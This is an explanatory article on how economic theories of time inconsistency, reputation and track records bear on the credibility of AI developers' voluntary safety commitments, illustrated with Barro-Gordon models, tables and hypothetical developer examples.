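# Reputation and track records as sources of credibility for AI safety commitments

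## What makes a safety promise credible?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that builds advanced AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and misuse, or hold them back until adequate safeguards exist. Since 2023, most large developers have made such promises, many in published policies known as safety frameworks. The developers mostly wrote the promises themselves, judge whether they have kept them, and can change the text. Economists have long studied this kind of promise in other settings, chiefly governments that borrow money and central banks that announce low inflation. One reason they give for why people believe such promises is reputation, meaning that the promiser will need to deal with the same people again or has shown by its past conduct what sort of promiser it is.

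A safety promise is hard to make credible because the developer gets much of the benefit before the promise becomes hard to keep. Early on, researchers who worry about dangerous AI agree to work there, cautious customers sign contracts, and legislators feel less pressure to pass a law. The difficulty comes later, perhaps all at once, when a strong model is ready, its safeguards are not, and a rival is weeks away from releasing something similar. By then the developer already has the early benefits, so it only has to compare what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose from then on by going ahead.

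### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when announced stops being best for its maker once others have relied on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic statement of the problem, and its simplest example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway, and army engineers then build the levees. Similarly, a government can promise a tax cut to firms that invest and withdraw it after they have invested. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) describes this case in its explanation of why Kydland and Prescott won the prize.

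The mathematics is short. Take two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in each, x₁ and x₂ what the public does, and S the objective that the policymaker wants to maximise. The public looks ahead, so its first choice depends on the policy it expects later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Its second choice is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When the second period comes, x₁ has already happened, and the policymaker chooses π₂ so that

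∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The added term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people did earlier. In the second period nobody can change what people did earlier, so the policymaker drops the term, and the two conditions give different answers. They agree only if the public's first choice did not depend on the later policy, or if that choice made no difference to the objective. (Kydland and Prescott call the policy that solves the shorter condition "consistent", which can confuse a newcomer, since the consistent policy is usually the worse one.)

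In a hypothetical but plausible case, an AI developer announces in its first year that it will not release any model able to help an amateur build a biological weapon until it has strong safeguards. Partly because of this promise, a legislature shelves a licensing bill and several well-known safety researchers relocate to join the company. In its third year, the developer has such a model, but the safeguards are six months away. The developer already has two of the benefits it sought by making the promise, and keeping it would now mean losing six months of sales.

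A safety promise can lack credibility even when everyone involved is honest. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even for a government that wants exactly what its citizens want. AI developers differ from such a government because they have investors to repay and competitors to beat, and Stokey remarks that an incentive to mislead is unsurprising where interests conflict. Even so, leaders who sincerely care about safety can reason that the public is better off with their company in the lead than with a careless rival there, and release the model for that reason.

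A developer can change course without being time-inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside as a minor complication, because a plan can specify what to do in each circumstance that may arise. A developer that goes ahead because its tests showed less danger than it feared may still be following its plan. Time inconsistency arises when a circumstance the plan covered occurs and the developer no longer wants to do what it planned.

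### Rules and discretion

A rule is a course of action fixed in advance, which may depend on stated conditions. Discretion means choosing whatever looks best at each moment, taking others' expectations as given. The older argument for rules was that officials might be ignorant or serve special interests. *Rules versus Discretion* (Barro, 1984) recounts that this gave no obvious reason to constrain a clever, well-meaning official. Kydland and Prescott supplied one by treating a rule as a commitment, much like a binding contract. On this view, full discretion is like a contract with no terms, because the official promises only to do whatever suits him best later.

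AI developers have mostly made conditional promises. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain capability. The most demanding version is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required protections are not ready.

Adding conditions to a rule makes it more sensible but harder to check. Barro warned that outsiders can easily confuse a genuine contingency with cheating, and that a policymaker will tend to blame bad results on an emergency. He preferred to limit the conditions to well-defined events such as major wars. Kydland and Prescott likewise wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious. They also wanted rules to change slowly, and suggested a two-year delay before new ones took effect.

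Safety frameworks fall far short of that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do or check whether it kept its word. The median framework scored about 18 per cent, and a developer that copied every competitor's best practice would still have scored only 54 per cent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five large developers, but these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not always make clear who decides.

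Some of the vagueness comes from honest uncertainty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based its first framework on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and pointed out where the comparison fails. Laboratories know which germs belong at the highest level, but nobody had yet built the systems that the higher AI levels cover, so the company expected to start acting on parts of the policy before it could specify the rest. A precise rule written in 2023 might have been wrong. But a rule that leaves room for correction also leaves its author a good deal of discretion. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including a new major version in February 2026. The company did not have to wait anything like two years to make these changes.

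### Three sources of credibility

If a developer's own document lets it change its mind about a safety promise, people need another reason to believe the developer, and there are three possible reasons.

Someone outside may be able to force the promiser to keep its word, or penalize it for breaking it. Barro's example is the patent. Once an invention exists, a government could make it cheaper for everyone by cancelling the inventor's rights, but formal law and the difficulty of changing it hold the government back. Legal protection can still fail, as it did in 1933, when the Gold Standard Act did not protect Americans who held gold or contracts payable in gold. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists contracts, delegation and hardware, alongside reputation, among the devices for making commitments. Several countries used delegation for monetary policy,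 handing decisions to independent central bankers with a stated goal of stable prices. The counterpart for AI would be an outside body with the power to stop a release. Developers have not gone that far in their own frameworks, though the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, and laws in the United States and the European Union have begun to impose duties on developers.

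The second possible source of credibility is the promiser's interest in future dealings. A government that borrows abroad usually puts up no collateral. It repays largely because a default would deter future lenders, which Barro considered the main deterrent to default for the debtor countries of his day. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, showed that repeated dealings can, within limits, substitute for a formal rule. An AI developer's future dealings include contracts, recruitment and legislative hearings. The developer can also raise the stakes by making its commitments public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as a way of "tying hands", because a company that backs down may suffer political, reputational or monetary losses. The strength of this incentive depends on how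 the value of future dealings compares with what the developer would gain now by breaking its promise.

The third source of credibility is character or conviction. Some promisers would keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it, because they care about the outcome or about their word. Outsiders can only infer this. It is also less stable in a company than in a person, since the people with the convictions can resign or lose control to a board or investors. Stokey analyzes a similar case, in which power passes at random between a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one. The public's fear of what the short-sighted government would do harms the far-sighted one, which has to distort its own policy to compensate. A careful chief executive whom the board may replace next year faces similar doubts, however sincere she is.

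### What a track record can tell an observer

A track record is the observable history of promises kept, revised and broken, with the circumstances of each. It bears on the second and third sources, but the reasoning differs. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes expecting someone "to do something" from believing someone "to be something". The expectation rests on repetition and the threat of punishment, while the belief is about a hidden trait, and observers revise it as evidence comes in. Cabral calls the first "trust" and the second "reputation", but acknowledges that economists use "reputation" for both.

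Suppose a developer has delayed three releases to finish its safety tests. One explanation is that delaying was good for business, because its main customers are banks and hospitals that would have left after a scandal. An observer who accepts this explanation should expect a fourth delay as long as those customers still matter to the developer and could still leave. If a rival is about to take the whole market, the three earlier delays provide very little evidence about whether the developer will delay again, and even thirty would not provide much more.

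The other explanation for the delays is that the company's leaders take the danger seriously. If so, they should also be willing to delay when it would hurt the business. But the record supports this explanation only if the earlier delays were expensive enough that a company without such convictions would have gone ahead. Three one-week delays in a quiet season are equally consistent with both kinds of company. And if the leaders who ordered the delays have since left, the record is evidence about people who no longer make the decisions.

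Delays that a regulator ordered are weak evidence for either explanation. They mainly show that the regulator had the power to order them.

A company's record of behaving well for years while good behaviour was profitable, even if genuine, does not justify counting on it to behave well when that would be ruinous.

### Safety frameworks and the people who rely on them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a typical framework sets out how the developer will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond with information security, deployment limits and internal accountability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions connected with the AI Action Summit, notes that developers often set capability thresholds for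 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous action by models. Anthropic (2023) described its concern as catastrophic risk, meaning large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, either through misuse or by acting against its designers' intentions.

Several audiences use these documents to make different decisions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that developers express good intentions to one another as well as to users and regulators. Rivals may have the most immediate decision to make, because a company that expects its competitor to wait can wait too. Customers build products on a model and would find it costly to switch. Some staff choose an employer partly on safety. Investors put in money based on how they expect the company to handle risks that could bring lawsuits or a ban. The public, which has the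 least information, decides how much risk it will tolerate.

Governments rely on the promises because they have little other information. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is trying to catch up. In the British government's 2024 announcement of the Seoul commitments, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield similarly said that the public and government leaders could not see enough to assess the risks. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also quoted there, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them too, but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

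### The main promises, 2023 to 2024

- 21 July 2023. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out. They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Half of the eight appear under the heading "Earning the Public's Trust".

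- 19 September 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and committed itself to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summed up the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

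- 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. As UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit in early 2025 and to state which risks it would deem intolerable. In the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later, by METR's count.

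The wording grew much stronger in those ten months. The White House list commits a company to testing a model but does not specify what happens if the model fails. The two later promises commit the company to stopping, but both let it judge when it must. Under the Seoul text, the signatories also set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". All three were voluntary, so at the outset their credibility depended very little on outside enforcement and almost entirely on what the developers stood to lose in later dealings and on the convictions of their leaders.

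## How can repeated dealings enforce a promise without a binding rule?

Repeated dealings enforce a promise when the promiser would lose more later, through lost trust, than it would gain now by breaking its word. Barro and Gordon modeled this with a central bank that chooses the inflation rate, and worked out how strict a promise the fear of losing trust can support. In their main example, this fear can support a fairly strict promise, provided the bank cares enough about the future, but never a perfect one.

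### Why surprise inflation pays

The central bank in the model dislikes inflation, but it gains when inflation is higher than people expected. When the bank creates more money than firms and workers foresaw, output rises and unemployment falls for a while. The government also gains, because unexpected inflation reduces the real value of its debt. It owed about $1 trillion in 1981, and Barro and Gordon estimated that one per cent of unexpected inflation would have taken about $10 billion off that value. By comparison, the government earned only about $8 billion that year by creating money. If lenders expect the inflation, they ask for a higher interest rate, and the gain disappears.

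The bank's cost in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they made their plans, and a and b are positive numbers. The term (a/2)π² is the harm from inflation, and it grows faster than inflation does: twice the inflation does four times the harm. The term b(π − πᵉ) is the benefit from surprise, which is zero when people guess correctly. The bank tries to minimise its costs over time, giving next period's cost a weight of q, the discount factor. A patient bank has a q close to 1.

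### Discretion, the ideal rule and cheating

Suppose first that the bank has discretion and chooses whatever inflation minimises z, treating πᵉ as fixed. The derivative of z with respect to π is aπ − b, which is zero when

π = b/a.

People can do this calculation too, so they expect inflation of b/a. Nobody is surprised when the bank chooses it, so unemployment is the same as it would have been anyway, and the bank bears a loss of (a/2)(b/a)² = b²/2a. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) had already described this outcome. The bank cannot escape it by choosing low inflation once, because people would still expect b/a, and inflation below what they expected would raise unemployment.

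Now suppose the bank can bind itself in advance to a rule that everyone believes. Expected inflation then equals actual inflation whatever rate the bank picks, so the surprise term is zero. The best choice is π = 0, which gives a cost of zero.

If people believe in the zero-inflation rule but nothing binds the bank to it, the bank can cheat. Its best choice of inflation is again b/a, because πᵉ does not appear in the derivative of its cost. The bank's cost is then b²/2a − b²/a = −b²/2a.

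| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating a trusting public | 0 | b/a | −b²/2a |
| Ideal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | b/a | b/a | b²/2a |

Cheating gives the best result for everyone, including citizens, because the bank in this model shares their goals and a surprise relieves real problems such as unemployment. But the bank cannot regularly surprise people who understand its incentives. The temptation to cheat also makes the ideal rule hard to keep, and a bank that cannot keep the rule ends up with discretion, the worst of the three outcomes.

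### Temptation and enforcement

To see whether trust can replace a binding rule, Barro and Gordon assumed that people believe the bank's announced rule as long as last period's inflation matched their expectations. If it did not, people expect the discretionary rate, b/a, for one period, and the bank can do no better than to deliver it. After that period, people believe the bank's rule again.

The temptation is what the bank gains now by cheating. For a promise of zero inflation it is the difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of −b²/2a, so

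temptation = b²/2a.

The enforcement is the present value of what the bank loses later. It will spend the next period under discretion, at a cost of b²/2a, when it could have spent it under the rule at no cost. Since the loss is one period away,

enforcement = q · b²/2a.

Because q is less than 1, the temptation is always larger. The bank would break a promise of zero inflation, and people can work this out in advance, so they never believe the promise.

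A less strict promise can survive. Suppose the bank promises some positive rate of inflation π, below b/a. Keeping the promise costs (a/2)π². Cheating means delivering b/a to people who expected π, which costs b²/2a − b(b/a − π). Subtracting one from the other gives

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)².

The loss next period is the gap between the cost of discretion and the cost of keeping the promise, discounted once:

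enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²].

The bank wants the lowest π at which enforcement is at least as large as temptation, and it finds this by setting the two equal. Since (b/a)² − π² is the product of (b/a − π) and (b/a + π), a factor of (b/a − π) cancels from both sides and leaves b/a − π = q(b/a + π). Solving for π gives the best enforceable rule:

π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

With q = 0.9, this is 0.1/1.9 of the discretionary rate, or about 5 per cent. With q = 0.5, it is a third. The harm depends on the square of inflation, so it is about 0.3 per cent of the harm under discretion in the patient case (q = 0.9) and 11 per cent in the impatient case (q = 0.5). As q falls towards zero, the outcome approaches that of full discretion.

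Raising π slightly from zero reduces the temptation at a rate of b but barely reduces the enforcement, because a little inflation does hardly any harm. So a promiser can sometimes make a promise credible by loosening it slightly, and can make a credible promise lose its credibility by tightening it.

How far the bank must fall short of the ideal rule depends on the cost function. Barro and Gordon point out that temptation and enforcement balance exactly at q = 1 because of the function they chose. With another function, a bank with q below 1 might be able to sustain the ideal rule. Under either function, a promiser that cares more about the future can keep a stricter promise.

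### Biting the bullet

So far b has been constant. In practice, the benefit from surprise inflation is much greater at some times than at others, such as during a war, when the government badly needs money. Barro and Gordon therefore consider a bank that sees the current value of b before it acts, while people have already formed their expectations without knowing it.

The ideal rule now depends on b. The bank should set inflation at (b − b̄)/a, where b̄ is the average value of b, so inflation is positive when b is above average and negative when b is below average. Negative inflation looks perverse here, because unexpectedly falling prices bring on a recession and there seems to be no reason to cause one in a calm period.

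A made-up example shows why. Let a = 1, and let b be 1 in calm periods and 3 in emergencies, which are equally common. The ideal rule sets inflation at −1 in calm periods and +1 in emergencies, so people expect zero on average. The bank loses 1.5 in each calm period and gains 2.5 in each emergency, for an average gain of 0.5 per period. Suppose the bank instead holds prices steady in calm periods to avoid recessions, but still inflates in emergencies. People now expect inflation of 0.5. The bank loses only 0.5 in a calm period, but its gain in an emergency falls to 1 because people expect part of the inflation. The average gain drops to 0.25. In Barro and Gordon's phrase, the bank does better to "bite the bullet" in calm periods, when the loss from doing so is relatively small, because this lowers expected inflation, which helps most in an emergency.

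The ideal contingent rule is not enforceable either, because the bank is tempted to skip the deflation it requires in calm periods. If q is constant, the best enforceable version adds (b̄/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q) to inflation in every state. In the example, with q = 0.9, inflation becomes roughly −0.9 in calm periods and +1.1 in emergencies.

Barro and Gordon also let q, the weight the bank gives to the next period, vary. The ideal rule does not depend on q, because q has no effect on today's costs and benefits, but the enforceable rule does. When q is low, the bank cares little about keeping people's trust next period, so it would break a strict promise, and the best rule people will believe permits more inflation. Wars are likely to lower q and raise b, the benefit of surprise inflation, so the model predicts that promises will be loosest during wars.

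### How long distrust lasts

Barro and Gordon assume that distrust lasts one period, which they define, in effect, as the time over which the bank can benefit from cheating before people adjust. The strength of enforcement depends a good deal on this assumption. If the bank could restore its reputation instantly, it would lose nothing by cheating, so enforcement would be zero and people would expect discretion from the start. An apology that immediately restored full trust would have the same effect, however sincere it was.

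If distrust lasts n periods rather than one, the bank loses the benefit of the rule in each of them, so the sum q + q² + … + qⁿ replaces q in the formula. Once this sum reaches 1, even a promise of zero inflation is enforceable. The table shows inflation under the best enforceable promise as a share of the discretionary rate.

| Length of distrust | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
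| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One period | 5% | 33% | 60% |
| Two periods | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| Three periods | 0% | 7% | 51% |
| Permanent | 0% | 0% | 50% |

One extra period of distrust is enough to hold a patient promiser to the ideal, but even permanent distrust gets a very impatient one only halfway to it, because most of the punishment falls in a future it hardly cares about. How much longer distrust would add to a promise's credibility therefore depends on how much weight the promiser gives to the future.

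In the basic model, permanent distrust, which Barro and Gordon compare to "capital punishment", has no drawback because nobody cheats in equilibrium, so nobody has to carry out the threat. This changes if inflation depends partly on events outside the bank's control and people cannot fully distinguish bad luck from bad faith. They might then withdraw trust whenever inflation passes some critical level, and sometimes they will punish a bank that kept its word. Since punishments now occur and do harm, the best length for them is probably finite.

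### Which equilibrium?

In economics, a reputational equilibrium is a stable pattern in which a party keeps its promises for fear of losing trust, and the model has many of them. Even with distrust fixed at one period, the bank can sustain any announced inflation rate between π* and b/a. With q = 0.5, the range runs from a third of the discretionary rate to the full rate. Barro and Gordon pick out the best equilibrium by supposing that the bank announces it and everyone goes along. They acknowledge that they have no comparable way to settle how long distrust will last. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, identified two shortcomings of the earlier approach, that it allows many equilibria and that it needs dealings with no known last period. He turned instead to a model in which the public is unsure what type of policymaker it faces.

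Having many equilibria is a practical problem as well as a mathematical one. People can understand the bank's incentives perfectly and still settle on high inflation, because each of them expects it and the bank then has no reason to keep inflation lower. Researchers can use theory to work out which outcomes repeated dealings could sustain, but they have to observe behaviour to find out which one occurs.

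Duffy and Heinemann (2021), in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, did so in a laboratory, with 480 students in their six main treatments. In each group of five, one student played the central bank and four tried to forecast inflation. The instructions described containers of water instead of inflation, to keep students' opinions about real central banks from affecting their choices. After every round the computer rolled a die and ended the game on a six, so the chance of another round was always five in six. This probability takes the place of q. The best average inflation was 40, and a bank that didn't care about its reputation would be expected to produce 80. Duffy and Heinemann chose numbers that made low inflation a possible equilibrium.

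Inflation averaged 45 when the bank had to fix its policy before the others made their forecasts, and 75 when it could choose afterwards. Concern for reputation closed only about an eighth of the gap between 80 and 40. Duffy and Heinemann concluded that reputation was "a poor substitute for commitment".

They also tested remedies short of commitment. In one treatment the bank announced its intentions without being bound by them. Forecasters gave the announcements some weight and predicted too little inflation, which at first helped the bank reduce "unemployment". The bank's payoff fell from 91 per cent of the best possible in the first fifteen rounds to 73 per cent in the last fifteen, as inflation rose and the announcements lost their effect. In another treatment forecasters learned after each round exactly what the bank had done. This did not reduce inflation either, which averaged 79.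 Committees of three brought it down to 67, still far above the level with commitment, although one of the eight committees came close to the ideal.

The experiment is discouraging, but its reputations were short-lived. A game lasted about six rounds on average, and then the computer formed new groups and usually chose a new bank. A company with twenty years of business ahead of it has more to protect. Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Duffy and Heinemann report that Van Huyck and colleagues (2001) studied "dictators" who could tax the harvests of "peasants", and found that reputation partly substituted for commitment, with better results when planting paid more. Arifovic and Sargent (2003) saw low inflation emerge in three-quarters of their sessions, with some backsliding. But their bank acted without seeing the forecasts, so it could not deliberately exploit forecasters' trust.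 AI developers usually decide after others have relied on them, as the bank does in Duffy and Heinemann's design.

### Laxity in place of inflation

The model carries over to an AI developer if laxity takes the place of inflation. Let x be how far the developer's real safety effort falls short of the ideal, and xᵉ the shortfall that observers expect. The developer's cost per release is then

z = (a/2)x² − b(x − xᵉ).

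This is an illustration, not an estimate. The numbers below are invented and describe no actual company.

The term (a/2)x² is the harm that laxity does to the developer, such as accidents, misuse of its models, stolen weights and lawsuits. Assuming that this harm grows faster than the laxity is reasonable if the developer drops its least useful tests first. The term b(x − xᵉ) is what the developer gains by being laxer than observers think. It releases the model earlier and spends less on testing, while keeping the customers, staff and political goodwill it won with its promise.

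If observers expect the laxity, most of this gain disappears. Customers test the model themselves or ask for a lower price, researchers leave or want more money to stay, and legislators return to regulation. A developer with full discretion therefore has the same problem as the central bank. Everyone expects it to cut corners, and it does, so it gets none of the benefits of seeming careful.

Suppose a full testing programme takes twenty weeks, and that under discretion the developer would skip ten of them, so that b/a = 10. If the developer gives its next release a weight of q = 0.9, and a breach loses it observers' trust for one release, the best promise that observers can believe leaves out about half a week of testing. If q is only 0.5, because the developer might run out of money before its next release, the best believable promise leaves out more than three weeks. In either case, observers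 who knew q would not believe a promise of all twenty weeks.

Suppose the developer skips ten weeks anyway and observers find out. They then assume its next release has had ten weeks of testing, regardless of how much it had. Testing that release fully would earn the developer no extra credit, so within the model it has no reason to do so. Barro and Gordon's punishment also does not depend on the size of the offence. A developer that has decided to skip more than it promised will lose the same trust for one extra week as for ten, so it may as well skip all ten. Real observers probably do distinguish between small and large breaches, which is useful because it gives the developer a reason to limit a breach.

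The contingent version applies to frameworks with an escape clause, a stated condition under which the developer may depart from its commitment. Observers will account for the clause's use in their expectations, so a developer that wants to relax its safeguards in an emergency and keep their trust has to be stricter in normal times than it would otherwise choose. If it does only the minimum in normal times and invokes the clause when a rival gets close, observers will come to expect the average of the two.

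### Where the analogy strains

The central bank in the model wants to minimise the same things as the public, so Barro says there is "no principal-agent problem", meaning no conflict between the policymaker and the people it acts for. A developer's goals differ from the public's in at least one way that affects the result. It gains from releasing early even if everyone knows exactly how little testing it did, and some of the harm from a bad release falls on other people.

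Adding a term to the cost function shows what this changes. Let each week of skipped testing be worth a fixed amount c to the developer, expected or not, so that

z = (a/2)x² − b(x − xᵉ) − cx.

Even if it could bind itself completely, the developer would now promise a shortfall of c/a and not zero. Under discretion it would choose (b + c)/a, and the best promise it can make believable is

x* = c/a + (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

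However patient the developer is, x* never falls below c/a. If c/a is four weeks, even the most trustworthy developer openly skips four weeks of testing while fully keeping its promise. Reputation can hold a developer to its own preferred policy, but it does not bring that policy closer to what the public would choose. This is a serious limit on the analogy, since developers mostly write their own safety promises.

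The comparison with AI developers is also strained because people in the model learn the inflation rate every period, whereas outsiders may learn of a skipped test years later or never. The model can account for late discovery, because a period lasts as long as the results of cheating do. If a developer gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before and breaches come to light within a year, the enforceable shortfall is about 5 per cent of the discretionary one. If breaches take five years to come to light, the weight on the next period is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, and the shortfall rises to 26 per cent. If outsiders never learn of a breach, it has no effect on their trust.

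The model also has only one policymaker, whereas several AI developers compete with one another. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance arrangements, points out that rivals can undercut a developer by spending less on safety, and that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. In the model, a rival's lower standards raise b. Suppose two developers like the one above each start with b/a = 10, and each week of testing one of them skips adds half a week to the other's b/a. With q = 0.5, the best believable promise for each goes from skipping 3.3 weeks to skipping 4. With q = 0.9, it stays at about half a week. On these invented numbers, rivalry does the most damage where the fear of losing trust was already weak. A race may also lower q, if the developers think that whoever falls behind will not survive to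 benefit from its reputation. However, competition also lets customers who distrust one developer switch to another, while citizens cannot easily switch central banks.

Finally, the punishment in the model happens without anyone deciding to punish. After a breach, people forecast more inflation, and they are right to. Barro notes that each person is one among many and wants only the best forecast, so no one has a reason to feign trust or distrust in the bank. Some of a developer's losses would work the same way, such as a fall in its share price as investors revise their forecasts. Much of the rest depends on people choosing to take on a burden. A customer has to rebuild its software around another model, an engineer has to resign, and a legislature has to find time for a bill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that there is no forum where developers must justify their safety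 decisions, so these people also have no obvious occasion to act together. If they all notice the breach but carry on as before, they will expect the developer to be laxer, but its losses will still be close to zero.

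## How do observers learn whether a developer means what it says?

Observers learn most about a developer when keeping a promise requires a large sacrifice, because a developer that only wanted to look careful would probably have broken it. This reasoning doesn't fit Barro and Gordon's model, in which everyone already knows what the central bank wants and its past conduct reveals nothing new about it. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that this is odd. In such a model, the situation after a hundred good years is identical to the situation on the first day, so a customer has no more reason to trust the firm than at the start, although most customers would trust it more.

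A second family of models explains why by assuming that people do not know the promiser's type, which is a fixed trait. For example, a developer may be committed to its promise, or it may be an opportunist that keeps the promise only when doing so benefits it.

### The opportunist's imitation

Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, applied this idea to governments and inflation. They borrowed it from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who had studied why a chain store might fight new rivals at a loss. In the model, a government is either committed or opportunistic. The committed type cares only about inflation and always keeps it at zero. The opportunist has the same preferences as Barro and Gordon's central bank, so it would gain from surprise inflation, but it can imitate the committed type for a while to protect its reputation.

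Two periods are enough to show how the imitation works. Let p be the public's belief that the government is committed, and measure costs in units of b²/2a, the cost of one period under discretion. In the last period the opportunist no longer benefits from a good reputation, so it chooses inflation of b/a. The public expects this with probability 1 − p, and the opportunist's cost is 1 − 2p. The cost falls as p rises because the inflation surprises the public more.

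In the first period, inflating gains the opportunist 1 unit but reveals its type, so p drops to zero. Keeping inflation at zero preserves p and lowers the next period's cost by 2p, which is worth 2qp today. Imitation therefore pays only if

p ≥ 1/(2q),

where p is the public's belief after it has seen zero inflation. With q = 0.9, p has to be at least 0.56.

Suppose the public starts with p = 0.3. The only stable outcome is for the opportunist to imitate with probability 0.34, which is just enough for zero inflation to raise the public's belief to 0.56. If opportunists always imitated, zero inflation would teach people nothing, p would stay at 0.3, and imitation would not be worthwhile. If they never imitated, zero inflation would prove commitment, and any opportunist would then want to imitate. In a companion paper, *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime*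 (1985), Backus and Driffill make the government unsure about the public as well, and both sides randomise and learn until the uncertainty is gone. With more periods, an opportunist has more to protect, so it imitates for longer and stops only towards the end, as Kreps and Wilson and also Milgrom and Roberts had found for the chain store.

A committed government does badly at first. In the example, people expect inflation of 46 per cent of the discretionary rate in the first period. The government delivers zero, and the resulting recession causes a loss of 0.92 units, nearly as large as the loss under discretion. Backus and Driffill used this result to explain why governments that set out to reduce inflation may bring on recessions. A careful AI developer could face the same problem in its early years, paying for full safety testing while customers and legislators still think it is probably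 cutting corners.

In Barro and Gordon's model, a more patient promiser can make a stricter promise believable. But a more patient opportunist also has more reason to imitate, so good conduct is weaker evidence of character. If q were 0.6, the opportunist would imitate only 9 per cent of the time, and one period of zero inflation would raise the public's belief from 0.3 to 0.83.

### Updating on kept and broken promises

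Observers in these models revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If a committed developer always keeps its promises, and an opportunist would have kept this one with probability k, then after seeing the promise kept they should believe that the developer is committed with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)k].

In a hypothetical case, observers initially assign a probability of 0.3 to a developer being committed. An opportunist would keep an easy promise, such as publishing a summary of its tests, with probability 0.9. It would keep a hard one, such as holding back a finished model for six months while a rival releases its own, with probability 0.2.

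| What observers have seen | Chance that an opportunist would do the same | Belief that the developer is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.30 |
| One cheap promise kept | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Fifteen cheap promises kept | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| One costly promise kept | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Two costly promises kept | 0.04 | 0.91 |

Keeping one hard promise is about as strong evidence of a developer's sincerity as keeping fifteen easy ones. Even this overstates the value of the easy ones, because the calculation treats each as a separate test that an opportunist might have failed. If an opportunist keeps its easy promises for a single reason, such as having a good compliance department, it will probably keep all fifteen or none, so the last fourteen add very little evidence.

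Announcing a commitment takes even less effort. An opportunist that wanted to avoid regulation would have signed the Seoul commitments as readily as a committed developer, so k is close to 1 and an observer's belief hardly changes. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* uses evolutionary game theory and also concludes that a statement of ethical intent is informative only if the companies that make such statements reliably behave better. The paper considers how easily a company could send a signal without doing what it implies, and cautions that signals demanding enough to be hard to fake may also be too demanding for a company that wants to stay competitive. It adds that companies do not choose which of their actions others will read as signals, so observers can learn from conduct as well as announcements.

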